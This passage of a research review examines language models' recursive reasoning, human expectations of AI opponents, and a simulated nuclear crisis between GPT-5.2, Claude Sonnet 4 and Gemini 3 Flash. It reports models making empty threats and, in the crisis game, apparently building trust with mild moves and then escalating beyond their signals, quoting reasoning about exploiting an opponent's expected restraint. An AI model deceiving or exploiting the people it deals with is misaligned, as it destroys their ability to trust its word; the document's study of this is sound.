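The people could not reread the stories, so the comparison favours the models. Extended thinking greatly raised the models' average on four-layer questions, to about 60%.

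The answer format also mattered. When the models could pick from seven options, Claude Opus 5.5's score across all the questions about the written narratives rose from 34% to 92%. GPT-6 Sol's score hardly changed, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's fell from 36% to 30%. A single score on such a test is therefore a poor guide to how many layers a model can handle.

Many of the errors look like failures to keep track of the layers. You et al. found that, in two smaller models they examined closely, at least half of the wrong answers to four-layer questions were correct answers to a question with fewer layers. When the four main models, with extended thinking, only had to list who saw what and an ordinary program worked through the layers, accuracy on four-layer questions rose to 83%. A purchasing agent could divide the work in the same way by keeping a written record of what the manager has seen it do.

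### Acting on beliefs in two games

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models use beliefs about an opponent to choose their moves. It compared 2,099 runs of language models with 251 people, all playing against scripted opponents. The model runs date from August to October 2025 and used GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek's chat model of the time.

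In the first game, an inspection game of 150 rounds, the player was an employee who chose whether to work or shirk, while an employer chose whether to inspect. Shirking earned the employee more than working if the employer didn't inspect, and less if it did. The employer was a program that tracked how often the employee worked and allowed for what the employee would expect from its past inspections. An employee with a fixed habit therefore did badly.

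In some runs, Sohail and colleagues asked the model only for its choice. In others, they first asked it to predict the employer's move, a technique called social chain-of-thought. They did not try this with GPT-5, which already reasons before answering.

| Player | Points per round, choice only | Points per round, prediction first |
|---|---|---|
| People | about 27 | – |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 |
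| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 |

GPT-5 and the prompted GPT-4.1 did not differ significantly from people. Every other combination earned significantly less.

Prompting models to predict the employer's move before choosing their own raised every model's score, but apparently not always because the predictions were accurate. GPT-4.1 predicted better than chance, DeepSeek no better, and Gemini significantly worse, yet Gemini's earnings rose by more than half. Without the prompt, DeepSeek had worked in only 1.4% of rounds and GPT-4.1 in 4.8%, which made them easy to catch. Part of the benefit probably came from getting them to work more often.

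The second game was rock-paper-scissors against opponents programmed to reason at depth 0, 1 or 2, with 40 rounds against each. Players gained 1 point for a win and lost 1 for a loss. The researchers renamed the three moves J, Q and Z to avoid the models' known biases towards particular words. Because of cost and technical problems, only GPT-5 and DeepSeek took part, in 1,700 runs, alongside 184 people.

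GPT-5 outscored people and DeepSeek against opponents of every depth, and was the only player that improved as opponents grew deeper. With each extra level, its average score per round rose by 0.06 points, while people's fell by 0.03 and DeepSeek's by 0.23. Asking DeepSeek to make a prediction before playing halved its decline but left its overall score unchanged, so it must have lost against simple opponents roughly what it gained against deeper ones.

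The conditions favoured the models here too. Every prompt included the last ten rounds and GPT-5 had no time limit, whereas people had to remember the rounds and move within three seconds. The result doesn't show that people can't do the same reasoning. In practice, though, an AI purchasing agent would have these advantages over a busy sales manager.

### Inferring depth from choices

A high score doesn't reveal how the player earned it. Sohail and colleagues therefore wrote down several possible strategies as formulas, fitted each to the recorded choices, and checked which one best predicted choices left out of the fitting. They compared four strategies for the inspection game:

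- Reinforcement learning repeats whatever has paid well and ignores the employer.
- Fictitious play tracks how often the employer inspects and responds to that, which is first-order reasoning.
- Influence play also allows for how the employer will react to the player's own choices, which is second-order reasoning.
- A mixed strategy works at a fixed rate and learns nothing.

An influence player updates its estimate of the chance that the employer won't inspect:

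new estimate = old estimate + η × (employer's move − old estimate) + κ × (own move − what the employer expected)

The employer's move counts as 1 if it doesn't inspect, and the employee's move counts as 1 if it works. Suppose the employee's old estimate of the chance of no inspection is 60%, and the employer thought there was a 30% chance that the employee would work. The employee works, and the employer doesn't inspect. With η = 0.3 and κ = 0.1, the employee's new estimate is 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.7, or 79%. A fictitious player, for whom κ is zero, would arrive at 72%. The estimate is seven points higher because the employee reasons that an employer who has just seen unexpected work has less reason to inspect.

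Influence play was the best fit for people and GPT-5, and also for GPT-4.1 and Gemini when they predicted first. When DeepSeek predicted first, its best fit changed from reinforcement learning to fictitious play.

The best of four formulas can still describe a player badly, so Sohail and colleagues also used each winning formula to simulate play and compared the result with the real player's behaviour. The simulated people worked, switched and earned about as much as the real ones. The GPT-5 simulation matched the real model's rate of working and earnings, but it switched between working and shirking in 43% of rounds, compared with 53% for GPT-5 itself. For DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 without the prediction prompt, the simulations worked in 66% and 59% of rounds, while the real models hardly ever worked, so the reinforcement learning formula that won for those two does not explain their behaviour.

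Another reason to trust the formula more for people is that those with a higher κ switched more and earned more, as expected if κ measures second-order reasoning. Runs of the same model were too similar for this check. Because of that similarity, 100 runs of GPT-5 are closer to one player measured 100 times than to 100 players.

In rock-paper-scissors, CHASE, which tracks a player's changing beliefs about the opponent's depth, best described the play of people and of DeepSeek without the prediction prompt. A simpler related model, which keeps a running confidence in each depth, best described GPT-5's play. When the researchers used CHASE to estimate beliefs round by round, GPT-5 mostly played one level above its opponent at all three depths. People and DeepSeek did so reliably only against the simplest opponent.

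This reading left out the 45% of rounds in which no single depth had a probability above one half. A bigger problem is that players who matched their opponent's depth more often did not score significantly higher in any group. If matching depth wins the game, that link should show up, at least among people, who varied a good deal.

### A study that found shallower players

Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, also used rock-paper-scissors but found no sign of recursion in people or models. They took existing records of 411 people who had each played 300 rounds against one of 15 programs, and had four models play the same programs: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT 5.1 and the smaller, openly available GPT OSS 120B.

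Some programs followed a fixed rule 90% of the time, such as playing whatever beats the opponent's last move. Others looked for patterns in the opponent's moves to predict and counter the next one. The three leading models beat the rule-following programs more often than people did, mainly because they spotted the rules sooner. GPT OSS 120B got worse as the games went on. No player could exploit the most complex rule, and all players did worse against most of the programs that adapted.

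To explain the choices, Wang and colleagues used a search system called AlphaEvolve, in which a language model proposes short programs that predict a player's next move. The system keeps the programs that predict well without being complicated, and the model then modifies them. The best simple program for people tracked how often the opponent had played each move. The best one for the two Gemini models tracked how often each move followed each previous move, and the best one for GPT 5.1 kept an even more detailed table.

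None of these programs allowed for the possibility that the opponent might be modelling the player. In level-k terms, people and models were all level-1 players, and the leading models won more because they kept better records.

The choice of language models probably does not explain the disagreement with Sohail and colleagues. GPT-5 and GPT 5.1 are closely related, and the two studies' results also differ for people.

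The opponents explain more of the difference between the two studies' results. Recursive reasoning does not help against a program that follows a fixed rule, because the program does not model the player. Sohail and colleagues also told their participants that they were playing another person, while participants in the other study knew that their opponent's strategy was fixed. In the earlier experiments by Devaine and colleagues, people did better against programs that modelled them when they thought they were playing a person.

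The opponents can't be the whole explanation, because second-order reasoning would have helped against the programs that looked for patterns, yet the search found no sign of it. The methods also differ. Sohail and colleagues did not include a formula that tracks which move tends to follow which, although such a formula best described the Gemini models and GPT 5.1. A player that tracks this can beat an opponent who reasons recursively by noticing, for instance, that the opponent often plays paper after a draw on rock. GPT-5's apparent depth may partly come from such tracking. AlphaEvolve searched for one simple program to describe all the players of a kind against every opponent, so it could have missed recursion that only some players used, or used only sometimes. Fitting each study's formulas to the other's data would be a fairly easy way to test whether the methods explain the difference.

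### Games in which depth doesn't show

Researchers also disagree about what these tests should measure. In the workshop proceedings *ToM4AI 2026*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) describe a gap between scientists' and engineers' views of what theory of mind consists of.

Zhang and Sarkar (2026) point out in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* that in many games, players at different reasoning depths make the same move. Suppose two people divide ten coins and get nothing if their claims add up to more than ten. A level-0 player claims six, so a level-1 player claims four, and a level-2 player claims six. An observer who sees a claim of six can't tell whether the player reasoned two levels deep or not at all.

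They therefore built games in which every level up to at least nine leads to a different move. In one, two players each ask for a number from 50 to 70 and receive that amount. A player who asks for exactly two less than the other gets a bonus of 24, and a player who asks for exactly one less gets a bonus of 8. A level-0 player asks for 70, level 1 for 68, level 2 for 66, and so on down to 50 at level 10. In another game, five players sit in a ring and the right answers are 20, 17, 14, 11, 18 and 15, in that order, so a model can't succeed by always subtracting the same amount.

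Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek v4 Pro played two versions. In one they received a description of the opponent's depth, and in the other they saw 30 of the opponent's past moves, which included some random variation. The table gives the range of exactly correct moves across the four models, using the past moves with the least variation.

| Game | Told the opponent's depth | Shown past moves |
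|---|---|---|
| Number request | 49–91% | 81–91% |
| Five-player ring | 41–87% | 55–66% |
| Auction in which everyone pays their bid | 54–93% | 10–18% |
| Dividing 20 units | 49–88% | under 3% |

When told the depth, three of the models were usually right even at level 8, well beyond what people manage, though one of the three, Gemma 4, tended to fail at levels 9 and 10. Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest scores in the first column. Beyond level 4, it tended to play one level short because its written reasoning took the wrong number of steps, though each step was correct. This error begins roughly where the description switches from words about the opponent's sophistication to a bare level number, so Sonnet may have been counting levels differently. When it saw past moves instead of being told the depth, it did much better at the number request and somewhat better in the ring.

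Zhang and Sarkar read the low scores in the second column as a failure to infer depth from behaviour. Their own payoffs suggest another explanation, because they counted only the best reply to the opponent's most likely move as correct. In the number request, the deepest opponent usually asks for 52, so the correct answer is 50. The models asked for 70 in 64 of 80 trials. But with the experiment's random variation, that opponent asks for 52 only about 76% of the time. Asking for 50 then earns about 68 on average, while asking for 70 earns a certain 70, so the answer scored as wrong was the better choice.

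The same problem could account for much of the collapse in the division game. If two claims add up to more than 20, the player with the smaller claim gets 80% of it and the other gets nothing. If the claims are equal, neither player gets anything. When the opponent usually claims 15, only 14 counts as correct. But the opponent would also claim 14, 13 or 12 fairly often, and against that mixture a claim of 12 earns about 8.4 on average, compared with about 5.5 for a claim of 14. A model that responded sensibly to the claims it saw would therefore have had an accuracy close to zero.

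A player can reach a correct answer from past moves with little recursion, because finding the opponent's most common move and responding to it takes one step, however many levels deep the opponent reasons.

### Reasoning or following a trend

*Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate reasoning from pattern-following by using a game in which the past is irrelevant. Fifty GPT-5 agents each decided whether to join a shared project. An agent that joined received a private value plus a bonus for every participant, minus a cost that everyone could see. In equilibrium, the number who join depends only on the current cost, so agents that work this out should do equally well whatever order the costs come in.

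The agents faced the same six costs in different orders, with and without a record of earlier rounds. The table shows how far the number of participants was typically from equilibrium when the bonus was small.

| Order of costs | No record | Last three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Falling | 9.0 | 2.1 |
| Jumping, converging | 15.9 | 7.3 |
| Jumping, diverging | 17.2 | 3.3 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the record helps mainly when costs follow a trend, which would mean that the agents extrapolate instead of reasoning about one another. The first three rows fit that reading reasonably well, but the last doesn't. In that row, the record cut the error by about 14 participants, more than in either order with a trend. Their best evidence is the converging order with a large bonus, where the error fell only from 18.7 to 14.2.

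The design also has a weakness, because the past is irrelevant only if everyone already plays the equilibrium, and without a record these agents were far from it. The number of others who joined last time was therefore useful evidence about how the others think, and a good reasoner would have used it. The experiment shows that GPT-5 agents depend on a record of play to coordinate, but it can't show whether they extrapolate from the record or use it to revise their beliefs about each other.

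### Matching depth to one manager

The number of levels a model can reach is probably not the main limit on how well it reads bluffs. Most people reason one or two levels deep, and the leading models can follow at least that many when told how the opponent reasons. The purchasing agent has to work out how the manager reasons without being told. GPT-5 had 40 rounds to learn how each opponent played, but a manager who threatens every spring gives the agent only one observation a year.

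Miscounting levels of reasoning also matters more with threats than in the guessing game, where a player who stops one level short still lands near the right number. In the biscuit dispute, an agent that underestimates a calculating bluffer by one level takes her for honest and yields when it should stand firm.

Keeping good records may be enough against a habitual bluffer, and the leading models seem to do this better than people. Records are less useful when two managers have the same record for different reasons, a problem that Zhang and Sarkar describe. One manager carries out every threat because she is honest by habit, while the other has been honest because she expects the agent to stand firm, so bluffing would gain her nothing.

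If the agent starts yielding to every threat, the first manager will stay honest and the second will begin to bluff. An agent that reasons about what each manager believes could predict this. One that only tracks patterns would have to learn it from empty threats, and it won't find out that a threat is empty as long as it keeps yielding.

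## What people assume about an AI opponent

The sales manager in the biscuit dispute knows that a program reads her emails, so what she threatens depends partly on what she thinks programs are like. She might expect the purchasing agent to calculate better than a human buyer, to settle for less, or to follow its rules whatever happens. Some evidence suggests that people expect each of these things of machines, and that they are sometimes wrong.

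### A guessing game against chatbots

*Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025) reports an April 2024 experiment in which 72 students played a guessing game won by the guess closest to two thirds of the average. Each student played in a group of three for a £3 prize, against two other students and later against ChatGPT and Claude. The instructions named the chatbots but not their versions, which were ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2.

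The average guess fell from 29 against students to 23 against the chatbots. Half of the students guessed lower against the chatbots, by an average of 18 points, while 38% guessed higher, by an average of 7. The number of students who chose zero, the equilibrium, rose from three to 11. Six of those 11 explained that the chatbots could reason their way to zero. Four expected cooperation because players who all choose the same number share the prize, but cooperating doesn't make the prize any bigger.

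Both chatbots in fact chose 50. Claude described 50 as a balance between guessing too high and too low. ChatGPT gave a similar reason and attributed it to the "centipede game", which is a different game.

The students' mistake cost them nothing. If the chatbots guess 50 and the student guesses g, the target is:

2/3 × (50 + 50 + g)/3 = (200 + 2g)/9

Both chatbots chose 50, so any lower guess wins a student the whole £3. A student who guesses zero faces a target of 22.2 and misses it by 22.2, while the chatbots miss by 27.8. A student who guesses 49 misses by 15.9 and the chatbots by 16.9. A student who took the chatbots for perfect reasoners therefore earned as much as one who correctly predicted 50. Any lower guess also wins whenever two opponents choose the same number above zero. The students could see the chatbots' choices only after the whole experiment had ended, so they could not have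 learned during the game that they had misjudged the chatbots.

The students always faced other students first, so some of the fall may come from practice. In three of the four sessions, they had already played several versions of the game before the one that Barak and Costa-Gomes used for the comparison. In those sessions the average fell by only 4.1 points, which could be chance. Zeros rose from 5.6% to 16.7% of choices, but this was also short of the usual standard for significance. The evidence that a minority of students expected perfect play from chatbots is stronger than the evidence that students in general expected more of chatbots than of each other.

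People's beliefs may have changed a good deal since then, because the models are much stronger and more people have used them. The experiments with people and newer models described below recorded what people did, but mostly do not establish what they expected.

### Bluffing against a machine

Research on bluffing against computers is older and comes largely from brain-imaging laboratories. Carter and colleagues (2012) had people play simplified poker against a human and a computer. The review *How social cognition can inform social decision making* reports that activity in the temporoparietal junction, a brain region involved in inferring what others believe, carried distinctive information about decisions involving social opponents. People may therefore think about a human opponent's mind in a way they don't think about a program, but brain activity alone can't show whether they bluff differently.

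A later study of simplified poker, *Distributed Neural Activity Patterns during Human-to-Human Competition*, did compare behaviour. People's overall choices, speed and results did not differ between computer and human opponents, and they found the two equally difficult. However, the most recent choices influenced the next one to a different degree. If this carries over to negotiation, the manager's bluff rate with human buyers is a reasonable first estimate of her bluff rate with the agent, but the timing of her bluffs may change.

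How the machine behaves also affects how people play against it. Ogawa and Kameda (2019), in *Dissociable roles of left and right temporoparietal junction in strategic competitive interaction*, had people play an economic game against a person, a program that learned from their choices, and a program that chose with fixed probabilities. People played much the same way against the learning program as against the person, but very differently against the fixed program. The manager may therefore treat a purchasing agent more like a person if it visibly adapts to them than if it sends the same reply every spring.

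### Bargaining with AI and lying to it

*Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) describes mixed evidence on whether people negotiate with AI as they do with each other, and the experiments on honesty are also mixed. In Diplomacy, people marked a larger share of their messages to Cicero as lies than of their messages to one another. In *Cooperate to Compete* (2026), a game of conquest in which players negotiate deals, people's follow-through rate was 65.4%, compared with 70.2% for the AI agents used as a reference. That gap is small relative to the margins of error, and it doesn't show whether people would have kept more of their deals with other people.

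In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play repeated games of the prisoner's dilemma between March and June 2026. Participants played against GPT-5.2 or another person, and knew which they faced. In each round, both players chose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. They earned 30 points each if both cooperated and 17 each if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 37 points and the other earned none. After every round, the game had an 80% chance of continuing.

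| Opponent | Chat | Rounds in which people cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | Once, before each game | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before every round | 85% |
| Another person | Before every round | 76% |

The gap between 85% and 76% was at the edge of statistical significance and had nearly disappeared by the last three games. Without chat, GPT-5.2 cooperated in at least 98% of opening rounds, while people did so in only 50% to 65%. People may not have expected it to cooperate, or they may have expected it to and taken advantage. Anwar and Georgalos didn't ask people what they expected, but they cite experiments by Jurgis Karpus and colleagues (2021) that support the second explanation. In those experiments, people expected an AI partner to be as cooperative as a human, yet cooperated with it less and felt less guilty about exploiting it. A purchasing agent that correctly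 predicts what the manager believes about it could still misjudge how willing she is to bluff it.

People also questioned the AI's word more. About 12% of their messages to GPT-5.2 dealt with credibility or reliability, compared with 2% of their messages to another person. Part of the difference could be a reaction to the AI's long messages about strategy. People also had three times as long to chat with the AI as with another person.

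Anwar and Georgalos conclude that participants kept their promises but carried out only half of their threats to punish a defector. Their tables show that this result mostly reflects the AI's behaviour. In the games with chat before every round, GPT-5.2 wrote about 544 of the 558 messages that contained a threat. In 108 cases, the sender made the threat just after the other side had defected, and the sender then defected in half of those cases.

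Even this count may overstate how often the AI bluffed. If GPT-5.2 forgave one defection and warned that it would punish the next, the count would include that warning as an empty threat. Still, anyone who assumed that a machine always punishes after mentioning punishment would have been wrong about GPT-5.2 fairly often.

The label "AI" can also change how people bargain when no AI is involved. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had 2,234 people in the United States bargain online in groups of three. Any two members could agree on how to split 12 points and leave the third with nothing. The screen described each opponent as human or AI, but people made all the decisions.

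In mixed groups, players labelled as AI earned about 18% less. When a player labelled as human faced one opponent of each kind, their first offer gave the "human" 3.3 points on average and the "AI" 2.4. The gap in earnings was about the same whether the instructions described the AI as independent or as acting for a person, and it didn't clearly narrow over ten rounds with the same partners.

People may offer an AI less because they expect it to accept less or because they think it deserves less, and Godazgar and colleagues can't separate the two explanations. Either way, the purchasing agent could misread a harsh opening demand. A human buyer can take such a demand as a sign that the manager is confident, but the agent has to consider that she may open this way with any machine.

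### Threats that a machine would carry out

The experiments so far put the AI on the receiving end or in an ordinary game. When an AI system would carry out a threat, its lack of human hesitation might make the threat more believable. Schelling illustrated commitment with a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the car, so that the other driver has to swerve. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) argue that a leader could do something similar by handing the decision to launch nuclear weapons to a computer, which takes no account of the consequences unless somebody programs it to.

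Respondents in three United Kingdom surveys read a scenario in which Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and Vladimir Putin had vaguely warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. They then read a version in which he explicitly threatened to respond with at least one nuclear weapon. In some versions he kept control of the decision, and in others an AI system would launch automatically if it detected a NATO attack. Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacked the Russian forces, and said whether they would support such an attack.

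In September 2023, 800 members of the public took the first survey. Automation raised their estimate of the threat's credibility by 12.3 percentage points compared with an explicit threat under Putin's control. It also raised the share who strongly opposed crossing the line from 10.9% to 20%. Their text stressed that a computer would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence for a second survey of about 1,060 people in February 2024. Automation still made the threat more credible, but it no longer clearly changed people's willingness to cross the line.

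The third survey, in October 2024, used the milder wording with 117 members of parliament, each of whom read all three versions.

| Members of parliament | Vague threat | Explicit threat, Putin decides | Explicit threat, computer decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Chance of nuclear use by accident if it doesn't | – | 26.3% | 28.2% |
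| Opposition to crossing the line (7-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |

The politicians thought the automated threat was only slightly more likely to be carried out, and the difference could easily be chance. But they were also slightly less willing to defy it, and that difference was statistically significant. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, since nobody can bargain with it. They may also have thought that backing down would be easier to explain to voters.

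The accident figures weaken the argument for automated threats, since a target has less reason to comply if the attack may come anyway. In the politicians' estimates, staying behind the line lowered the chance of nuclear use by about 12 points when Putin decided and 11 when the computer did, so automation gave them no more reason to comply. In the first public survey, automation raised the expected chance of an accidental launch by over 13 points, at least as much as it raised the credibility of the threat.

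This makes an automated launch system more like Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance than like the missing steering wheel. Schwartz and Horowitz note that the fear of accidents might itself persuade a target to back down. But much of the danger remains if the system stays switched on afterwards.

Automating a threat also works only if the other side knows about it. Respondents read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on, but a real government would have to find this out, along with whether anyone could override it. The Soviet Union's "Dead Hand" system, the closest real precedent, left the last step to an official in a bunker. Schwartz and Horowitz stress that automated threats gained credibility only in limited circumstances and that their findings are not an argument for building such systems. They interpret the politicians' results as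 a sign that the incentive to automate is limited.

### When each side overrates the other

If some people expect machines to be highly rational, and some models expect the same of people, both sides in a dispute could overestimate each other's rationality. No experiment described here has tested this combination, and the evidence for each error is limited. Only a minority of the students guessed zero against the chatbots, and the models that clearly overrated human rationality date from 2024.

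*LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025) complicates the account of what AI systems assume about people. It gave models the guessing game and described their opponents either as humans or as other AI models. As its title indicates, the models treated humans as less rational than themselves. An agent could do that and still overestimate how much calculation the sales manager puts into a routine email.

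Suppose she is unresolved this spring and threatens to stop deliveries because she does so every spring. She vaguely expects the agent to see through the threat, since a machine can search all her old emails. But the agent has no record of her and assumes that she calculates. It reasons that a calculating manager would fear exposure by a machine and would bluff in only 20% of the disputes in which she is unresolved. At that rate, 77% of threats are real and standing firm would cost $38,500 on average, so the agent yields and pays $30,000. In fact, she always bluffs when she is unresolved, so only 40% of her threats are real. Standing firm would have cost $20,000 on average, and nothing in this dispute.

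The agent was right about what she expected of it. Its mistake was to assume that she would act on the expectation.

Now the manager has to explain why a rational machine gave in to a threat she makes every year. She assumes the agent knew that her threats are real 40% of the time, and doesn't consider that it misjudged her. At that probability, paying $30,000 makes sense only if a stoppage would cost the retailer more than $75,000. She concludes that the retailer depends on her biscuits far more than she had thought, although a stoppage would still cost it $50,000.

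Neither side learns anything that would correct the mistake. The agent yielded, so it never finds out that she was bluffing, and she got her price, so she has no reason to doubt her explanation.

In the autumn she asks for a rise that would cost the retailer $60,000. To make the agent take her seriously, she signs a contract to sell the biscuits elsewhere if it refuses, confident that it won't. The agent believes her completely this time. But losing the deliveries would cost the retailer only $50,000, so the agent refuses. The deliveries stop, and she loses an account she meant to keep.

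## Language models in a simulated nuclear crisis

In a simulation, a researcher can record what both sides expect, whereas the manager and the purchasing agent could not see each other's expectations. In his nuclear crisis game between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, Payne recorded each side's signals and actions, what it thought of its opponent, and what it expected the opponent to do. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total.

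### How a game worked

Two fictional nuclear powers compete for territory. State Alpha has better technology and 1,944 nuclear warheads. State Beta has only 347 warheads but a much larger army. On each turn, the model leading a state went through three steps:

1. It judged whether the opponent's signals matched its actions and whether it carried out its threats. It also rated its own judgement and considered how well the opponent could predict it.
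2. It forecast the opponent's next action.
3. It chose a public signal and a private action, and explained how the action fitted the forecast.

Both sides chose their moves at the same time from a ladder of 30 options. The models saw only verbal descriptions of the options, not Payne's scores. The table shows some of the ladder.

| Score | Option |
|---|---|
| −95 | Surrender unconditionally |
| 0 | Return all forces to their positions before the crisis |
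| 40 | Hold large military exercises |
| 80 | Launch a full-scale conventional assault |
| 125 | Announce that nuclear weapons are under consideration |
| 350 | Target the opponent's forces with nuclear weapons and demand withdrawal |
| 450 | Hit a military target with a tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapon |
| 725 | Make several tactical nuclear strikes and threaten a larger attack |
| 850 | Target major cities and demand surrender |
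| 1,000 | Attack the capital and population centres |

The side that made the more aggressive move gained territory, and it gained more when the difference in scores was larger. Fighting also wore down both sides' forces. A lead of 5 points won the game outright. Nine games could run up to 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the deadline won.

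Each model saw its opponent's signals and actions from the last five turns. If the opponent had gone far beyond its signal with a nuclear-level move, a record of this lasted longer, losing about 15% of its weight each turn. A leader who threatened nuclear use and did nothing therefore had a clean record after five turns, whereas one who did far more than it had announced could stay under suspicion for ten turns or more. (Payne also writes that both sides saw the complete history, so the five-turn limit may not have been strict.)

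Payne also added accidents. When a model chose a move scored at 125 or more, the simulation had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with a move up to three steps higher. The chance was greatest when the model had judged the risk of miscalculation to be high. Only the side that had the accident knew the move was accidental.

### How often the models did what they announced

Claude and GPT-5.2 matched their signals in nearly three quarters of their turns, and Gemini in half.

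| Model | Matched its signal | Exceeded it | Fell short of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% |

Payne counted an action as matching a signal if their scores were within 50 points of each other. This is lenient at the bottom of the ladder, where a leader could announce exercises (40), launch a full-scale assault (80) and still be counted as keeping its word. It is strict near the top, where a leader who announced a nuclear test (250) but made the next move up, a nuclear threat (350), was counted as breaking it.

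The timing of the signals is a bigger problem. In Payne's description of the procedure, the opponent saw each signal only on the next turn, alongside the action that went with it. A false signal could therefore damage the sender's reputation, but it couldn't mislead the opponent about the move it described. Elsewhere Payne contradicts this by calling signals a channel of communication within the turn. His released code should show which version is right. If signals did arrive late, the table measures how often signals and actions differed, but not how often a bluff worked.

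A receiver deciding whether to yield to a nuclear threat also needs to know how often the sender carried out its earlier nuclear threats. The match rate combines those threats with mild announcements that are easy to honour. Payne's published tables don't give this figure for each model, though his data should be enough to calculate it.

### Was Claude building trust in order to exploit it?

Claude seemed to keep its word about small moves and break it about large ones.

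| Score | Matched | Exceeded its signal | Fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 200 | 84% | 3% | 13% |
| 200 to 500 | 27% | 70% | 3% |
| Above 500 | 40% | 60% | 0% |

Payne reads this as a strategy to build trust while the stakes were low and exploit it once the conflict turned nuclear. He adds that opponents failed to adapt, although the pattern was visible in their records. If he is right, an opponent's reliability at low stakes is a poor reason to trust it at high stakes.

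But the table probably can't support that conclusion. Payne doesn't say whether its scores are for the signals or the actions. He refers to "mid-level" and "high-level actions", so he seems to have sorted the turns by what Claude did. To predict Claude's action from its announcement, a receiver needs the turns sorted by what Claude announced.

The choice makes a large difference. Suppose that on 80 turns a leader announces a move scored at 100, and on 20 turns it announces one scored at 400. Whichever move it announces, it keeps its word 80% of the time and makes the other move the rest of the time.

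| | Did 100 | Did 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Announced 100 | 64 turns | 16 turns |
| Announced 400 | 4 turns | 16 turns |

When its moves are sorted by the action taken, this leader looks like Claude. It matched its signal in 64 of its 68 small moves, or 94%, and exceeded its signal in half of its 32 large ones. But its small and large signals were equally reliable, so an opponent would have had no pattern to learn. Large actions tend to exceed their signals because more of the possible signals lie below them than above.

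Accidents may exaggerate the pattern further. The tournament had 46, all at 125 or above, and each raised the score. Payne's rates imply that the three models exceeded their signals about 105 times in total. In at least one turn-by-turn listing, he gives the result of an accident as the model's action. If he did the same when calculating the rates, up to 46 of those 105 cases were not deliberate.

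The samples are also small. Claude took about 190 actions, and its overall rates imply that only about 30 were in the middle band and about a dozen in the top band.

Claude's private reasoning gives Payne's account some support. Payne's summary, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), quotes a turn on which Claude wrote that its opponent probably expected restraint because of Claude's earlier responses, and that a dramatic escalation would exploit this. On that turn, Claude was relying on its record of mild actions, which it could have done without ever sending a signal.

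The purchasing agent should therefore examine every threat in the manager's record. If it looks only at the times when deliveries stopped, it will miss all her bluffs.

### What the models expected of each other

The models kept track of each other's reliability. Opponents rated recent signals from Claude and GPT-5.2 "highly credible" about half the time, but did so only 21% of the time for Gemini, the least consistent model. They could do this by counting how often a model's actions matched its signals, without working out what it believed.

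Forecasting the next move was harder. The table gives the errors in points on the ladder.

| Forecaster | Average size of error | Average bias | Within 50 points | At least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 85 | 6 too high | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 43 too low | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini | 149 | 55 too high | 51% | 8% |

These figures don't show which model predicted its opponents best, because the models faced different opponents. Claude played GPT-5.2 in three of its six open-ended games against other models, and GPT-5.2's moves in such games averaged only 78 and seldom changed much. Payne also doesn't compare the forecasts with a simple rule, such as expecting the opponent to repeat its last move, so it is unclear how much the models' reasoning about each other improved their forecasts.

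GPT-5.2 tended to expect more restraint than its opponents showed, and it lost all four of its open-ended games against the other two models. Payne argues that it had earned the wrong kind of credibility, since opponents trusted it to hold back and therefore escalated freely. He notes that it had the highest rating for resolve, with opponents calling it "highly credible" 51% of the time. But that average includes the games with deadlines, and in the open-ended games the figure was 43%, slightly below Claude's 46%. Opponents clearly took advantage of GPT-5.2's restraint, but the ratings don't show that they found it unusually credible.

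### When a deadline made the record misleading

GPT-5.2 won six of its eight deadline games against other models and none of its other four games, and its average move rose from 78 to 200. If the six wins had been spread at random over the 12 games, all of them would have fallen in deadline games only about 3% of the time.

GPT-5.2's opponents had relied on its record to predict its moves. In one game with a 20-turn deadline, Gemini had seen GPT-5.2 threaten more than it carried out, and concluded that it had a "consistent pattern of 'say-do' gaps". On turn 19, Gemini forecast that GPT-5.2 would make an all-out conventional effort, scored at 100.

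| Turn | GPT-5.2's signal | Action it chose | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 175 | 175 | 175 |
| 18 | 350 | 80 | 80 |
| 19 | 725 | 725 | 1,000 |

Payne's paper gives two accounts of turn 19. According to several footnotes, GPT-5.2 chose full nuclear war, but in the main text it chose 725 and an accident raised this to 1,000. The accident is more likely, because the main text describes it in detail and Payne's summary lists two accidental all-out attacks and one deliberate one, which was Gemini's.

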